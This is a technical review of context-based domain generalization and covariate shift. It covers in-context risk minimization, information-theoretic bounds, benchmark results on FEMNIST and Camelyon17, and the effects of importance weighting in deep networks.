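Gupta and colleagues object that an average over the whole sample can lose important information about individual inputs. Suppose the right answer depends on how many of the earlier inputs exceed the current one, which is 1.5. The contexts (1, 4) and (2, 3) have the same average but need different answers, because one input exceeds 1.5 in the first context and two do in the second. Gupta and colleagues prove that any smooth summary built by averaging will also fail to distinguish some contexts that need different answers if it contains fewer numbers than the context has inputs. Kernel mean embeddings avoid this problem in theory because they can be infinite-dimensional, though Blanchard and colleagues use finite approximations to handle large datasets.

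In-Context Risk Minimization therefore gives the network the earlier inputs individually. It uses a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, which can draw on any earlier item in a sequence. Each training step picks a training environment at random and draws $t$ labelled examples from it. The network predicts the label of each input from that input and the ones before it, without seeing any labels. Training then adjusts the weights to lower

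$$\sum_{j=1}^{t}\ell\big(h(x_j;c_j),\,y_j\big),\qquad c_j=(x_1,\dots,x_{j-1}).$$

The weights stay fixed during deployment. Inputs from the new environment arrive one at a time, and each joins the context for the next prediction.

Under cross-entropy, the expected loss at each position splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[\ell(h(X;C),Y)\big]=H(Y\mid X,C)+\mathbb E\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y\mid X,C)\,\|\,h(X;C)\big)\big].$$

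The entropy $H(Y\mid X,C)$ is the average uncertainty about the label once the input and its context are known. The second part measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true ones, and is zero only when they match. The best network therefore outputs $P(Y\mid X,C)$ at every position.

At the start of a sequence there is no context, so this is $P(Y\mid X)$, and an ideal network trained this way gives the same answer as the pooled predictor. Gupta and colleagues prove that, as the context grows, the network's loss approaches that of the environment risk minimiser, provided the context eventually reveals everything about the environment that affects the answer.

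### How much uncertainty a context removes

A few lines of information theory show why. The starting assumption is that once the environment and the current input are known, earlier inputs carry no further information about the label. This holds if the examples are independent draws from one environment. Adding the context to $X$ and $E$ then leaves the uncertainty unchanged:

$$H(Y\mid X,E,C)=H(Y\mid X,E).$$

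The gap between the best context-based predictor and the best predictor that knows the environment is therefore

$$H(Y\mid X,C)-H(Y\mid X,E)=H(Y\mid X,C)-H(Y\mid X,C,E)=I(Y;E\mid X,C).$$

The last expression is a conditional mutual information. It measures how much learning the environment would still reduce the uncertainty about the label for someone who already has the input and context. Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much the label would reveal about the environment. For a discrete set of environments this gives

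$$I(Y;E\mid X,C)=H(E\mid X,C)-H(E\mid X,C,Y)\;\le\;H(E\mid X,C).$$

The excess loss can never exceed the remaining uncertainty about the environment, and it vanishes as the context identifies the environment.

For example, take two equally likely environments whose inputs follow normal distributions with means 1 and −1 and a standard deviation of 1. At $x=0$, the probability that $Y=1$ is 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second. An input of 0 is equally likely in both, so without context the best answer is 0.5, with 1 bit of uncertainty. Each context input $x_i$ adds

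$$\log\frac{e^{-(x_i-1)^2/2}}{e^{-(x_i+1)^2/2}}=2x_i$$

to the log-odds of the first environment. Four inputs that average 1 bring the log-odds to 8.

| Context | Probability of first environment | Best answer at $x=0$ | Uncertainty about the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 bit |
| One input of 1 | 0.881 | 0.805 | 0.71 bits |
| Two inputs averaging 1 | 0.982 | 0.886 | 0.51 bits |
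| Four inputs averaging 1 | 0.9997 | 0.8997 | 0.470 bits |
| Environment known | 1 | 0.9 | 0.469 bits |

With four inputs, predicting from context is only 0.001 bits worse than predicting with the environment known. The bound allows a gap of up to 0.004 bits, which is the uncertainty still left about the environment. The remaining 0.469 bits come from the label itself, which varies even within one environment, so no context could remove them.

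These guarantees hold on average over contexts, but an individual context can mislead the predictor. Four inputs from the first environment have a negative average about 2.3% of the time, and the predictor then favours the wrong environment. If the inputs in both environments had a mean of 0, the odds would stay at 1 to 1 and the best answer would remain 0.5, however many inputs the context contained.

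Identifying the environment is enough to determine its best predictor, but it may not be necessary. If two hospitals have the same relation between patches and diagnoses, confusing them does not make predictions worse. The long-context theorem therefore requires only that the context reveal $\theta_x^e$, a parameter representing the features of environment $e$ that matter for the query $x$.

### Three criteria

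Whether context can help at all in a given task is a narrower question. Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, answer it with three criteria, where $S$ is a set of further inputs from the same environment:

- The extra inputs carry information about the label beyond what the input itself provides: $I(S;Y\mid X)>0$.
- The extra inputs carry information about the environment beyond what the input itself provides: $I(E;S\mid X)>0$.
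- Knowing the environment would improve the prediction: $I(Y;E\mid X)>0$.

The first criterion defines what it means for context to help. The other two are necessary for it, because the extra inputs can help predict the label only through what they reveal about the environment. A developer can test these two with standard models, by checking whether extra inputs make the environment easier to predict and whether knowing the environment makes the label easier to predict.

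Müller and colleagues found that the tests can identify cases where extra inputs from an environment won't help. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, a single image was enough to recognise its style almost perfectly, so extra images could add little. In OfficeHome, which contains pictures of everyday objects in several styles, extra images made it easier to identify the environment, but even a classifier that was given the environment's identity was no better at naming the objects. The criteria also rule out any benefit from extra inputs under pure covariate shift, at least for models flexible enough to represent the true relation between inputs and labels.

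If the extra inputs fully reveal the environment, the third criterion is sufficient for context to help. Otherwise, the two testable criteria can both hold while context is useless. In an example adapted from Müller and colleagues, inputs at two hospitals are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and inputs at a third are spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5. Below 0.5, every patch is healthy at the first hospital and every patch is tumour at the second. Above 0.5, inputs and labels have the same relation at all three hospitals. Context can distinguish the third hospital from the others, but this doesn't improve predictions because all of that hospital's inputs lie above 0.5. Knowing the hospital would help with patches below 0.5, but these come only from the first two hospitals, which context cannot tell apart because their inputs have the same distribution.

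This example also reveals a gap in the theory of In-Context Risk Minimization. Gupta and colleagues state that even one context input lowers the best achievable loss, and that each further input lowers it again. They assume that the input and the environment are statistically dependent and that the two together contain everything relevant to the label. The three hospitals satisfy both conditions, yet no amount of context helps. In their proof, Gupta and colleagues represent the variables as a graph and infer that any two variables connected by an open path are statistically dependent. That inference requires a further assumption, faithfulness, which holds for most distributions but not for this one. One context input often does help, as the table above shows, but the stated conditions do not guarantee it.

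### From less uncertainty to fewer errors

A context can also reduce uncertainty about the label without reducing the number of errors. The dull violet patches have tumour rates of 90% at one hospital and 30% at the other, so the pooled predictor gives them a 60% chance of being tumour. A classifier based on that prediction marks them all as tumour and is wrong for 40% of them. A classifier that is given the hospital marks them as tumour at the first and healthy at the second. Its error rates are 10% and 30%, or 20% on average. But if the rates were 90% and 60%, both classifiers would mark every such patch as tumour and make the same errors. Knowing the hospital would still remove about 0.09 bits of uncertainty and improve the predicted probabilities.

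Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift*, make this precise. They treat unlabelled inputs as one kind of partial information $M$ about the environment; a written description of a hospital would be another. The lowest achievable error rates always satisfy

$$R^*_{\text{pool}}\;\ge\;R^*_{M}\;\ge\;R^*_{\text{full}},$$

for classifiers that know nothing about the environment, that know $M$, and that know the environment completely. Let the margin $\gamma(x,m)$ be the difference between the probabilities of the two likeliest labels given $x$ and $m$. Then

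$$\mathbb E\big[\gamma(X,M)\,\mathbf 1_{\text{disagree}}\big]\;\le\;R^*_{\text{pool}}-R^*_{M}\;\le\;P(\text{disagree}),$$

where "disagree" means that the best classifiers with and without $M$ give different answers. For the dull violet patches they disagree only at the second hospital, which supplies half of these patches and where the margin is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The lower bound is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, exactly the improvement from 40% to 20%.

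They also show that if the margin is always at least $\gamma$, and two independent draws of the information $M$ for a random input lead to different best answers with probability at least $\epsilon$, then using $M$ lowers the error rate by at least $\gamma\epsilon/2$. For the dull violet patches, $\gamma=0.4$ and $\epsilon=0.5$, so the guaranteed reduction is at least 10 percentage points, half the actual reduction.

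If one classifier is best in every environment, the gain is zero. Zhu and colleagues argue that this is true of most image benchmarks, since a dog has the same label in a photograph or a sketch, and that this explains why plain pooling has been so hard to beat there. The bounds also apply to the gap between $R^*_M$ and $R^*_{\text{full}}$, which comes from having only partial information. Blanchard and colleagues had shown when that gap is zero but had not bounded it in general.

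### Stable relations that context exposes

In Simpson's paradox, a trend that holds within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Müller and colleagues use it as an example of a setting where context helps. Their data form five clouds of points, one per environment. The output rises with the input within each cloud, but the clouds' centres lie along a falling line. A model trained on the pooled data learns the falling line and so gets the direction of the trend wrong in every environment. Because the clouds overlap, a single input of 2.5 could come from any of three environments, but a set of inputs from the same environment shows which cloud they came from.

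In a simplified version, each environment has its centre at $(m,-m)$, and the output rises by 1 for each unit of input. The relation within an environment is then

$$y=-m+(x-m)=x-2m.$$

For an input of 2.5, the answer is 2.5 if $m=0$, −1.5 if $m=2$ and −5.5 if $m=4$. The context average estimates $m$, so a single formula, $x$ minus twice that average, works in every environment. It also works in a new environment whose centre lies on the same line. The relation becomes stable because the context supplies $m$, which the pooled model lacked.

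Gupta and colleagues analyse a similar case with two inputs, where

$$y=\alpha x_1+\beta\mu_2^e+\varepsilon,$$

and $\mu_2^e$ is the average of $x_2$ in environment $e$. The value of $x_2$ for an individual example has no effect on $y$. But a pooled regression sees only $x_1$ and $x_2$, so it uses $x_2$ as a noisy substitute for its average. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated, this also distorts the coefficient of $x_1$, which becomes

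$$\alpha'=\alpha-\frac{\beta\,q\,s}{v_1(v_2+q)-s^2}.$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the variances of the two inputs within an environment, $s$ is their covariance, and $q$ is the mean of $(\mu_2^e)^2$ over the training environments. The input $x_1$ averages zero in every environment. If $\alpha$, $\beta$, $v_1$, $v_2$ and $q$ all equal 1 and $s$ is 0.5, then $\alpha'$ is about 0.71 instead of 1. This mistake adds little to the mean squared error while $x_1$ varies as it did in training, but it adds about 8 in a new environment where the variance of $x_1$ is 100 and the covariance is unchanged.

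A regression that also receives $\mu_1^e$ and $\mu_2^e$ learns the true coefficients and gives no weight to $x_2$. With enough context to estimate these averages, its only remaining error is the noise. Without context, if the model assumes an average of zero, the error rises by $(\beta\mu_2^e)^2$ but still does not depend on the variance of $x_1$.

Discarding $x_2$ because it varies between environments would fix the coefficient of $x_1$ but lose the term $\beta\mu_2^e$. Adding context fixes the coefficient and keeps the term. However, Gupta and colleagues supply the averages directly, so their example shows that the averages are useful but not that a network would learn to compute them.

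### Environments unlike any in training

The results on long contexts apply to contexts from the training environments. Inputs from a new hospital can form clear clusters without showing which cluster is tumour. Suppose the inputs with each label follow a normal distribution. Enough unlabelled inputs then determine the two distributions and their proportions, but swapping the two labels fits the inputs equally well.

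Gupta and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by comparing the new environment with the training environments. Their procedure lists the frequency, mean and covariance for each label in each training environment. It then fits two clusters to the new inputs, makes a list for each of the two ways to assign labels to the clusters, and chooses the list closest to that of any training environment.

With unlimited data, this gives the best possible predictions if the new environment falls in the Voronoi cells of the training environments. This means that the new hospital's true list must be closer to some training environment's list than to any copy of those lists with the two labels swapped.

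In the darkness example from the previous section, healthy patches at the old hospitals average 2 and tumour patches average 6, and only the averages change. The scanner adds 4, so the new clusters lie at 6 and 10. The two possible lists, (6, 10) and (10, 6), are at distances of 5.7 and 8 from (2, 6), so the procedure correctly labels the lighter cluster as healthy. A method that looked for the nearest gap failed on the same shift. With this single training list, the procedure succeeds whenever tumour is darker than healthy tissue, however far the clusters have moved.

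The procedure fails if the contrast is reversed. At a hospital where healthy patches average 7 and tumour patches 3, the true list (7, 3) is 5.8 from (2, 6), while the swapped list (3, 7) is only 1.4 away. The procedure then gives nearly every patch the wrong label. Adding a training hospital with reversed contrast, at (6.5, 2.5), would correct this but would cause a new error at a hospital whose true list is (3, 7). Its swapped list (7, 3) is 0.7 from (6.5, 2.5), while its true list is 1.4 from (2, 6), so the procedure would treat it as reversed. More varied training environments do not always make the inputs more informative, because they can include similar inputs with opposite labels.

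Real images are not normally distributed, so Gupta and colleagues extend the result to inputs that an unknown function generates from $d$ hidden, normally distributed variables. The hidden variables must be independent within each combination of label and environment, and there must be at least $2d+1$ such combinations that differ enough from one another. Three hospitals with two labels provide six combinations, enough for at most two hidden variables. Ten hidden variables would require at least eleven hospitals.

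### What the proofs assume

The long-context theorem assumes that an ideal function of the query and its context converges to the parameter $\theta_x^e$. This nearly assumes the conclusion, because such a function exists only if the inputs determine the relevant part of $P(Y\mid X)$. Blanchard and colleagues state the same requirement more openly by assuming that $P(Y\mid X)$ is a function of $P_X$. Neither assumption can be checked at a new hospital without labels. Labelled data from many hospitals can at least show whether those with similar inputs have so far had similar $P(Y\mid X)$.

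The theory also assumes that the context and the query come from the same environment. In the example with means of 1 and −1, suppose the context is four inputs from the first environment that average 1, but the query is a 0 from the second. The predictor outputs 0.9 when the true probability is 0.1. Its expected loss is about 3 bits, compared with 1 bit for the pooled predictor, so using context from the wrong environment is much worse than using none.

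Even within one environment, the examples may not be independent. Neighbouring patches from one slide often share a diagnosis, so the context can carry information about the label beyond what the hospital reveals. The gap derived earlier then becomes

$$H(Y\mid X,C)-H(Y\mid X,E)=I(Y;E\mid X,C)-I(Y;C\mid X,E).$$

The second term can make the gap negative, meaning that the best context-based predictor beats the environment risk minimiser. But a network trained on random draws from each hospital cannot have learned this dependence, so it may treat a run of tumour patches as a sign of a darker scanner.

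One safeguard is to check whether a context resembles those from training. Müller and colleagues do this by measuring how far the network's summary of a context lies from its nearest neighbours among the training summaries. They tested the check on coloured images of handwritten digits, where the background colour usually agreed with the label in training but usually disagreed in a new environment. The reversal is visible only in a set of images, where each colour now appears mostly with the other digits. With sets of 1,024 images, the check detected the new environment reliably enough for them to switch from a model that used colour to one that relied on shape.

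Such a check detects unfamiliar inputs, but not a change in which labels go with them. If a new hospital has healthy patches at 6 and tumour patches at 2, in equal numbers and with the same spread as before, its inputs have exactly the same distribution as those of the old hospitals. The context therefore passes the check, even though nearly every prediction is wrong.

Finally, the theorems concern the best possible predictor or, for new environments, a procedure designed for the proof. They do not show that gradient descent on a transformer finds either one from a finite number of environments. Low training loss does not determine how the network behaves in other environments, because many functions agree on the training environments and differ elsewhere. For example, when Müller and colleagues fitted linear models to the Simpson's paradox data, which match how the data were generated, context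 improved predictions in an environment left out of training. With more flexible non-linear models, predictions still failed in some cases when the left-out environment was at the end of the row, although its inputs revealed its position just as clearly.

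## Do models trained to read their context do better in experiments?

The theory of context-based prediction concerns ideal predictors, so only experiments can show how much real networks gain from context. The results differ widely between tasks. Unlabelled context clearly helps networks recognise handwriting. In tumour detection, a network trained with context did far better than a pooled model, but it did just as well without context at the new hospital.

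### Training a model to adapt

Zhang, Marklund and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Risk Minimization*, give the example of a handwritten "a" that could also be a "2". A pooled model classifies it as a "2", and so does their model when given only two unlabelled characters from the writer. Given a batch of 50, which includes other examples of both characters, their model correctly classifies it as an "a".

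Their method trains the adaptation step together with the classifier. Each training step picks an environment and draws $K$ labelled examples from it. The adaptation step $a$ sees only the inputs and changes the classifier's parameters from $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The adapted classifier $g$ then predicts the labels of the same $K$ examples, and training adjusts both $\theta$ and the adaptation step's own parameters $\phi$ to lower the loss:

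$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathbb E_e\!\left[\mathbb E\!\left[\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ell\big(g(x_k;\theta'),y_k\big)\right]\right],\qquad \theta'=a(\theta,x_1,\dots,x_K;\phi).$$

The labels affect training but never the adaptation itself, so the same step works on unlabelled inputs after deployment.

The adaptation step can take several forms. In one version, a second network turns each input into a list of numbers, and the classifier receives the average of these lists along with the input to classify. This is marginal transfer learning with neural networks in place of kernels. Another version recomputes the averages and variances that many networks use to rescale their internal signals. A third takes a gradient step on a learned loss function that needs no labels.

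The main test used FEMNIST, a collection of handwritten digits and letters in which each writer is an environment. On 35 new writers, the pooled model had an average accuracy of 79.1%, and the version with a context network had 86.4%. For the writer with the lowest accuracy, the two models scored 62.4% and 70.9%. The context network averaged only 81.6% when its training batches mixed characters from many writers, so most of the gain depended on training with one writer at a time.

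The results on distorted photographs were less stable. Zhang and colleagues first reported that the context network raised accuracy from 69.8% to 79.2% on CIFAR-10-C, a set of small pictures with added noise, blur and other distortions. After reworking their code and tuning all the methods further, they revised these figures to 70.4% and 70.3%, which left no gain.

The version that recomputes internal statistics also had mixed results. On microscope images of treated cells, it scored 31.2% and the pooled model scored 29.9%. Recomputing the statistics of a network that had not been trained for it lowered accuracy to 20.0%, so the training mattered. On satellite images, the trained version scored 42.0% and the pooled model scored 53.0%.

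### Accuracy with 0 to 100 context inputs

Gupta and colleagues tested In-Context Risk Minimization, which gives a transformer the earlier inputs individually instead of averaging them. An image network first turns each picture into features, and a 12-layer transformer processes the sequence. The competing methods used the same type of image network. For each method and run, the researchers tried five random hyperparameter settings and kept the one with the best validation accuracy. They report averages over three runs.

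The researchers used six datasets, including Camelyon17. FEMNIST had 262 writers for training and 35 others for testing. For CIFAR10-C and Tiny ImageNet-C, they trained on 56 types of distortion and tested on 22 others. ImageNet-R contains cartoons, sketches, toys and other renditions of familiar objects, and its test environments include art and origami. Rotated MNIST shows digits at 14 angles, all of which appear in training, though the steepest are rare, so it tests performance in uncommon environments rather than new ones.

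| Dataset | Pooled model | Context model, no context | 25 inputs | 50 inputs | 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 79.3% | 78.7% | 87.2% | 87.4% | 87.8% |
| Rotated MNIST | 94.2% | 93.6% | 96.1% | 96.2% | 96.2% |
| ImageNet-R | 58.9% | 57.4% | 59.7% | 59.6% | 60.5% |
| CIFAR10-C | 66.1% | 70.6% | 71.0% | 71.0% | 71.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 31.8% | 38.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 39.2% |
| Camelyon17 | 68.6% | 92.0% | 90.7% | 90.8% | 90.8% |

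Without context, the model is slightly less accurate than the pooled model on FEMNIST. Context raises its accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and nearly all of that gain comes from the first 25 characters. Accuracy for the worst writer rises from 59.8% to 70.6%. The pattern is the same on Rotated MNIST and ImageNet-R, but the gains are smaller.

Adding correct labels to the context improved average accuracy very little. Gupta and colleagues trained and tested a version of the model with labels in its context, and with 100 labelled characters it averaged 87.9% on FEMNIST, compared with 87.8% without labels. Accuracy for the worst writer rose more, from 70.6% to 74.9%. For most writers, then, this kind of model seems to learn almost as much from 100 unlabelled characters as from 100 labelled ones.

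In-Context Risk Minimization also performs well without context, because the first input in each training sequence has no context. Adaptive Risk Minimization always trains with a full batch, and in the same experiments its accuracy on FEMNIST was 84.6% with 100 context inputs and 49.5% with none.

### Gains that do not need context

On the last three datasets in the table, the context model beats the pooled model before it receives any test inputs. On Tiny ImageNet-C it leads by 7.4 points, and 6.5 of those are present without context. On Camelyon17 the whole lead is present without context, and accuracy falls by 1.2 points as context is added, though that drop is comparable to the variation between runs. The gains without context come from how the researchers built and trained the model, not from adaptation to the new environment.

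The theorem that an ideal network without context matches the pooled predictor applies only to the training environments, so it does not rule out such gains.

Gupta and colleagues suggest that training with context teaches the network to extract better features from each image. To test whether the context has to come from a single environment, they trained a second model on sequences that mixed all the training environments. With 100 test inputs, it scored 90.7% on Camelyon17 and 39.3% on Tiny ImageNet-C, both within 0.1 points of the original model. It did worse than the original on FEMNIST, with 80.9%, and on Rotated MNIST, with 92.7%, which was lower than even the pooled model's score.

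Their explanation is that context can help in two ways. A network can compare an image with others of the same class, in which case it matters little which environment those images come from. It can also learn a writer's style, but for that each training sequence must come from one writer. After mixed training, the network's features still contained information about style. A simple linear classifier could identify the training writer from them with about 70% accuracy, compared with 75% for the original model. The mixed model apparently had not learned to make much use of this information.

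The transformer might also have helped by making the network larger, so the researchers trained the same architecture without context as a control. It scored 77.4% on FEMNIST and 29.7% on Tiny ImageNet-C, both below the ordinary pooled model, so the architecture alone does not explain the gains. On Camelyon17 it scored 50.1%, which is no better than guessing when half the patches are tumour. That result is hard to interpret because something else may have gone wrong in training.

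Part of the context model's lead could also come from a detail of its training. On the larger datasets, Gupta and colleagues froze its batch normalisation layers, which rescale a network's internal signals, and they mention doing this only for their own method. These layers seem to matter a great deal on Camelyon17, where recomputing their statistics from 100 test inputs raised an ordinary network's score from 67.5% to 89.9%, almost level with the context model. A fair test would freeze the layers in the pooled model too.

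The pooled model's score on Camelyon17 is also imprecise. Its standard error of 7.8 points over three runs implies a standard deviation of about 13.5 points between runs. The context model's lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

### Which gains held up

Gupta and colleagues also reran Adaptive Risk Minimization, partly replicating the earlier work. The table compares their results with the original study's revised figures, using the version with a context network.

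| Dataset | Original study, pooled | Original study, with context | Rerun, pooled | Rerun, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 79.1% | 86.4% | 79.3% | 84.6% |
| Rotated MNIST | 93.6% | 96.3% | 94.2% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR10-C | 70.4% | 70.3% | 66.1% | 66.0% |
| Tiny ImageNet-C | 41.9% | 43.3% | 31.8% | 31.0% |

Both teams found a clear gain on FEMNIST and a smaller one on Rotated MNIST. Neither found any on CIFAR10-C, and the small gain on Tiny ImageNet-C disappeared in the rerun.

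The pooled models differ too. The original study's pooled model scored 41.9% on Tiny ImageNet-C, higher than the 39.2% that In-Context Risk Minimization reached with 100 inputs. Both teams trained on 56 distortions and tested on 22, but other details of their training may differ. The comparison is therefore rough, but it suggests that a better-trained pooled model could match the context model on this dataset. On CIFAR10-C, Mixup, which trains on blends of images and uses no test inputs, scored 72.8%, against 71.0% for In-Context Risk Minimization.

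Yan and Guo (2025), in *Context-Aware Self-Adaptation for Domain Generalization*, train a model on the source environments and then train a module that adjusts it to a new context, such as the average features of a small batch. They report state-of-the-art results on standard benchmarks. But their system also combines the predictions of several models, which often raises accuracy by itself, so its overall score does not show how much the context contributed. Later in 2025, Zhu and colleagues reviewed the field and judged that the practical benefits of unlabelled data "remain mixed".

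### Choosing tasks where context should help

If context helps only in certain tasks, results should be mixed. Müller and colleagues tested this by choosing some tasks that met their criteria and others that did not. For each task, they compared three predictors of the label: one used only the input, one also used a set of inputs from the same environment, and one also received the environment's identity.

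The Simpson's paradox data met the criteria, and context helped linear models on it even in a new environment. A single input was enough to identify the environment 86–91% of the time, and a set of 32 inputs was always enough.

A test with artificial images gave similar results. The task was to estimate an object's true size, which differed from its apparent size by a different fixed amount in each of four environments, as it might with four differently calibrated microscopes. Only the background colour revealed the environment, and the environments' colour ranges overlapped heavily. The environment could be identified from one image at most half the time, but from 128 images at least 98% of the time. Context again improved predictions in both familiar and new environments.

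Context brought no benefit on PACS or OfficeHome, as the criteria predicted. On PACS, a single image was enough to identify its style 99.7% of the time. On OfficeHome, using four images instead of one raised this figure from 86% to 98%, but knowing the style didn't help. However, Müller and colleagues used fixed features from CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images, which made the tasks much easier. Context might help more with weaker features.

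### Detecting a new environment and switching models

A set of inputs can also be used to detect an unfamiliar environment. Müller and colleagues used their check for unfamiliar contexts to choose between two models on Colored MNIST, where the task is to tell whether a coloured digit is below 5. The labels are deliberately noisy, so the digit's shape predicts them correctly only 75% of the time. The background colour predicts them correctly 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other, but only 10% in the test environment. A model that relies on colour is therefore more accurate in training than one that relies on shape, but much less accurate in the test environment.

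The system treats an environment as new if the summary of its inputs lies further from the five nearest training summaries than 95% of validation summaries do. It then switches from the colour-based model to the shape-based one.

| Model | Accuracy in familiar environments | Accuracy in the new environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, relying on colour | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Invariant model, relying on shape | 72.8% | 73.1% |
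| Switching, based on a set of inputs | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Switching, based on single inputs | 84.0% | 14.0% |

Switching between the models based on a set of inputs performs nearly as well as using the better model in each environment. The small loss in familiar environments is about what we would expect from a threshold that wrongly flags around 5% of familiar sets. Switching based on a single input barely helps, because one input is not enough to detect the reversal.

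The experiment depends on having a suitable invariant model. Müller and colleagues trained theirs on data in which colour had no relation to the label, and a developer would rarely have such data. Switching to that model also achieves much less than full adaptation would. In the new environment, a classifier that reversed the usual meaning of the colours would be right 90% of the time, but the system only stops using colour.

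Their last experiment, which had no invariant model to switch to, was to predict hourly bike rentals from the weather. Each season was an environment, and winter was left out of training. In the training seasons, context lowered the mean squared error slightly, from 2.21 to 2.09. In winter the error was 6.08 without context and 5.7 with it, a difference within the variation between runs. Yet sets of inputs separated winter from the other seasons perfectly, while single inputs did little better than chance. The change of season was therefore detectable from the inputs, but the effect of winter weather on rentals was not.

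## Can test inputs help when the input-label relation has not changed?

Müller and colleagues' criteria rule out any benefit from context under covariate shift only for models that can represent $P(Y\mid X)$ exactly. Real models approximate it. A small model cannot be accurate for every kind of input, and a large model trained on limited data tends to be accurate mainly where training examples were common. The developer can use unlabelled test inputs to see which kinds of input matter and train the model to be accurate on those.

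### Importance weighting

The developer wants low risk at the new hospital but has labels only from the old ones. Let $r_h(x)$ be the expected loss of predictor $h$ on input $x$, averaged over the possible labels. Under covariate shift it is the same at every hospital. If $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the densities of the source and target inputs, the risk at the new hospital is

$$R_t(h)=\int r_h(x)\,p_t(x)\,dx=\int r_h(x)\,\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}\,p_s(x)\,dx=\mathbb E_{P_s}\big[w(X)\,\ell(h(X),Y)\big],\qquad w(x)=\frac{p_t(x)}{p_s(x)}.$$

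The last expression is an average over the source distribution, so the developer can estimate it from the old labelled patches. If fatty patches are three times as common at the new hospital, each old fatty patch counts three times. The developer needs the new inputs only to estimate $w$, for example by training a second classifier to tell target inputs from source inputs. With equal numbers of each, an input that this classifier assigns to the target with probability $q$ gets the weight $q/(1-q)$. Reweighting cannot help with inputs that never occur at the old hospitals, because the developer has no labelled examples of them to reweight.

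Survey statisticians were already using such weights before Shimodaira (2000) worked out when they improve predictions, in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. With large samples, equal weights are best if the model class contains the true input-label relation, and the density ratio is the best weight if it does not.

A straight line fitted to a curve shows why. Suppose $y=x^2$, the source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 4, and the target inputs are spread evenly between 2 and 4. The weight is then 2 for inputs above 2 and 0 for the rest. Least squares gives these lines:

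| | Unweighted line | Weighted line |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | $4x-\tfrac{8}{3}$ | $6x-\tfrac{26}{3}$ |
| Prediction at $x=4$ (truth: 16) | 13.3 | 15.3 |
| Mean squared error, inputs from 2 to 4 | 1.42 | 0.09 |
| Mean squared error, inputs from 0 to 2 | 1.42 | 21.4 |

The curve did not change, but weighting still cuts the error on the target inputs to one sixteenth. It also makes the error much larger where there are no target inputs.

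If the developer fits a quadratic instead, the advantage disappears. The function $x^2$ has the lowest possible expected error at every single input, so it stays the best choice whatever the weights. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the same argument for models that predict probabilities. If $p_{\theta^*}$ is the true conditional distribution, then for every $x$

$$\mathbb E\big[\log p_{\theta^*}(Y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb E\big[\log p_{\theta}(Y\mid x)\big]=\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta^*}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\big)\ge 0.$$

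No other parameter does better at any input, so none does better on any mixture of inputs.

### The price in variance

Weighting makes the fit depend on fewer examples. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, $(\sum_i w_i)^2/\sum_i w_i^2$, which is roughly the number of equally weighted examples that would give the same precision. In the line example it is half the actual number of examples, but it can be far smaller. If the source inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the target inputs follow the same distribution shifted to mean $m$, the effective size is about $n/e^{m^2}$. For a thousand examples, that is about 368 when $m=1$ and 18 when $m=2$.

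Whether weighting helps therefore depends on the noise and the amount of data. Suppose the labels in the line example have noise with a standard deviation of 10. Excluding noise in the test labels, the expected squared error on the target inputs with $n$ training examples is about $1.42+200/n$ for the unweighted line and $0.09+400/n$ for the weighted one. The two errors are equal at 150 examples. The unweighted line is better with 50 examples (5.4 against 8.1), and the weighted line is better with 1,000 (0.5 against 1.6). Shimodaira accordingly recommends weights between equal weights and the full ratio for samples of moderate size.

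Images make the problem harder because they can differ in many ways unrelated to the label. A new scanner might add a faint border to every patch. The border makes the source and target inputs easy to tell apart, which makes the weights extreme, but correcting for it doesn't improve diagnosis. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) analyses how ignoring a shift that matters biases the predictor and how weighting for one that doesn't matter increases its risk. It proposes learning a compact representation that keeps what predicts the label, and computing the weights from that.

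### Why weights fade in large networks

A straight line fitted to a curve must be wrong somewhere, and the importance weights determine where. A large neural network can often classify every training example correctly, so it doesn't have to trade errors on some examples against errors on others. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested whether importance weights still matter in that case.

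They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, weighting one class up to 256 times as heavily as the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images a network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, no clear relation between the two remained. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image. Networks that differed only in their random starting point agreed 78% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first uses majority votes over nine runs, which are steadier than single runs. Mislabelling 5% of the training images did not restore the effect of the weights.

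The explanation lies in how cross-entropy behaves once a network has separated the classes. The loss on a correctly classified example is then roughly $e^{-sm}$, where $m$ is its distance from the boundary and $s$ is the overall scale of the network's outputs. Multiplying that loss by a weight $w$ gives

$$w\,e^{-sm}=e^{-s\left(m-\frac{\ln w}{s}\right)}.$$

A weight of 256 thus has the same effect as moving the example $5.5/s$ closer to the boundary. Training keeps raising $s$ because larger outputs lower the loss, so this shift shrinks towards zero. For linear models, earlier theorems show that the boundary converges to the one with the widest margin, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan later gave a formal account for deep networks in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (2021).

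Penalising large network weights (L2 regularisation) stops $s$ from growing. This restored part of the effect of importance weighting, but how much it corrected the model then depended on the strength of the penalty. Discarding examples of one class also had a lasting effect, because it changes which points the network has to fit. Even without these measures, the effect of importance weights can take a long time to fade. When Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned a language model to recognise paraphrases, the most heavily weighted versions needed over 100 passes through the data to settle. Developers usually stop after three or four, so importance weights may well still matter in ordinary fine-tuning.

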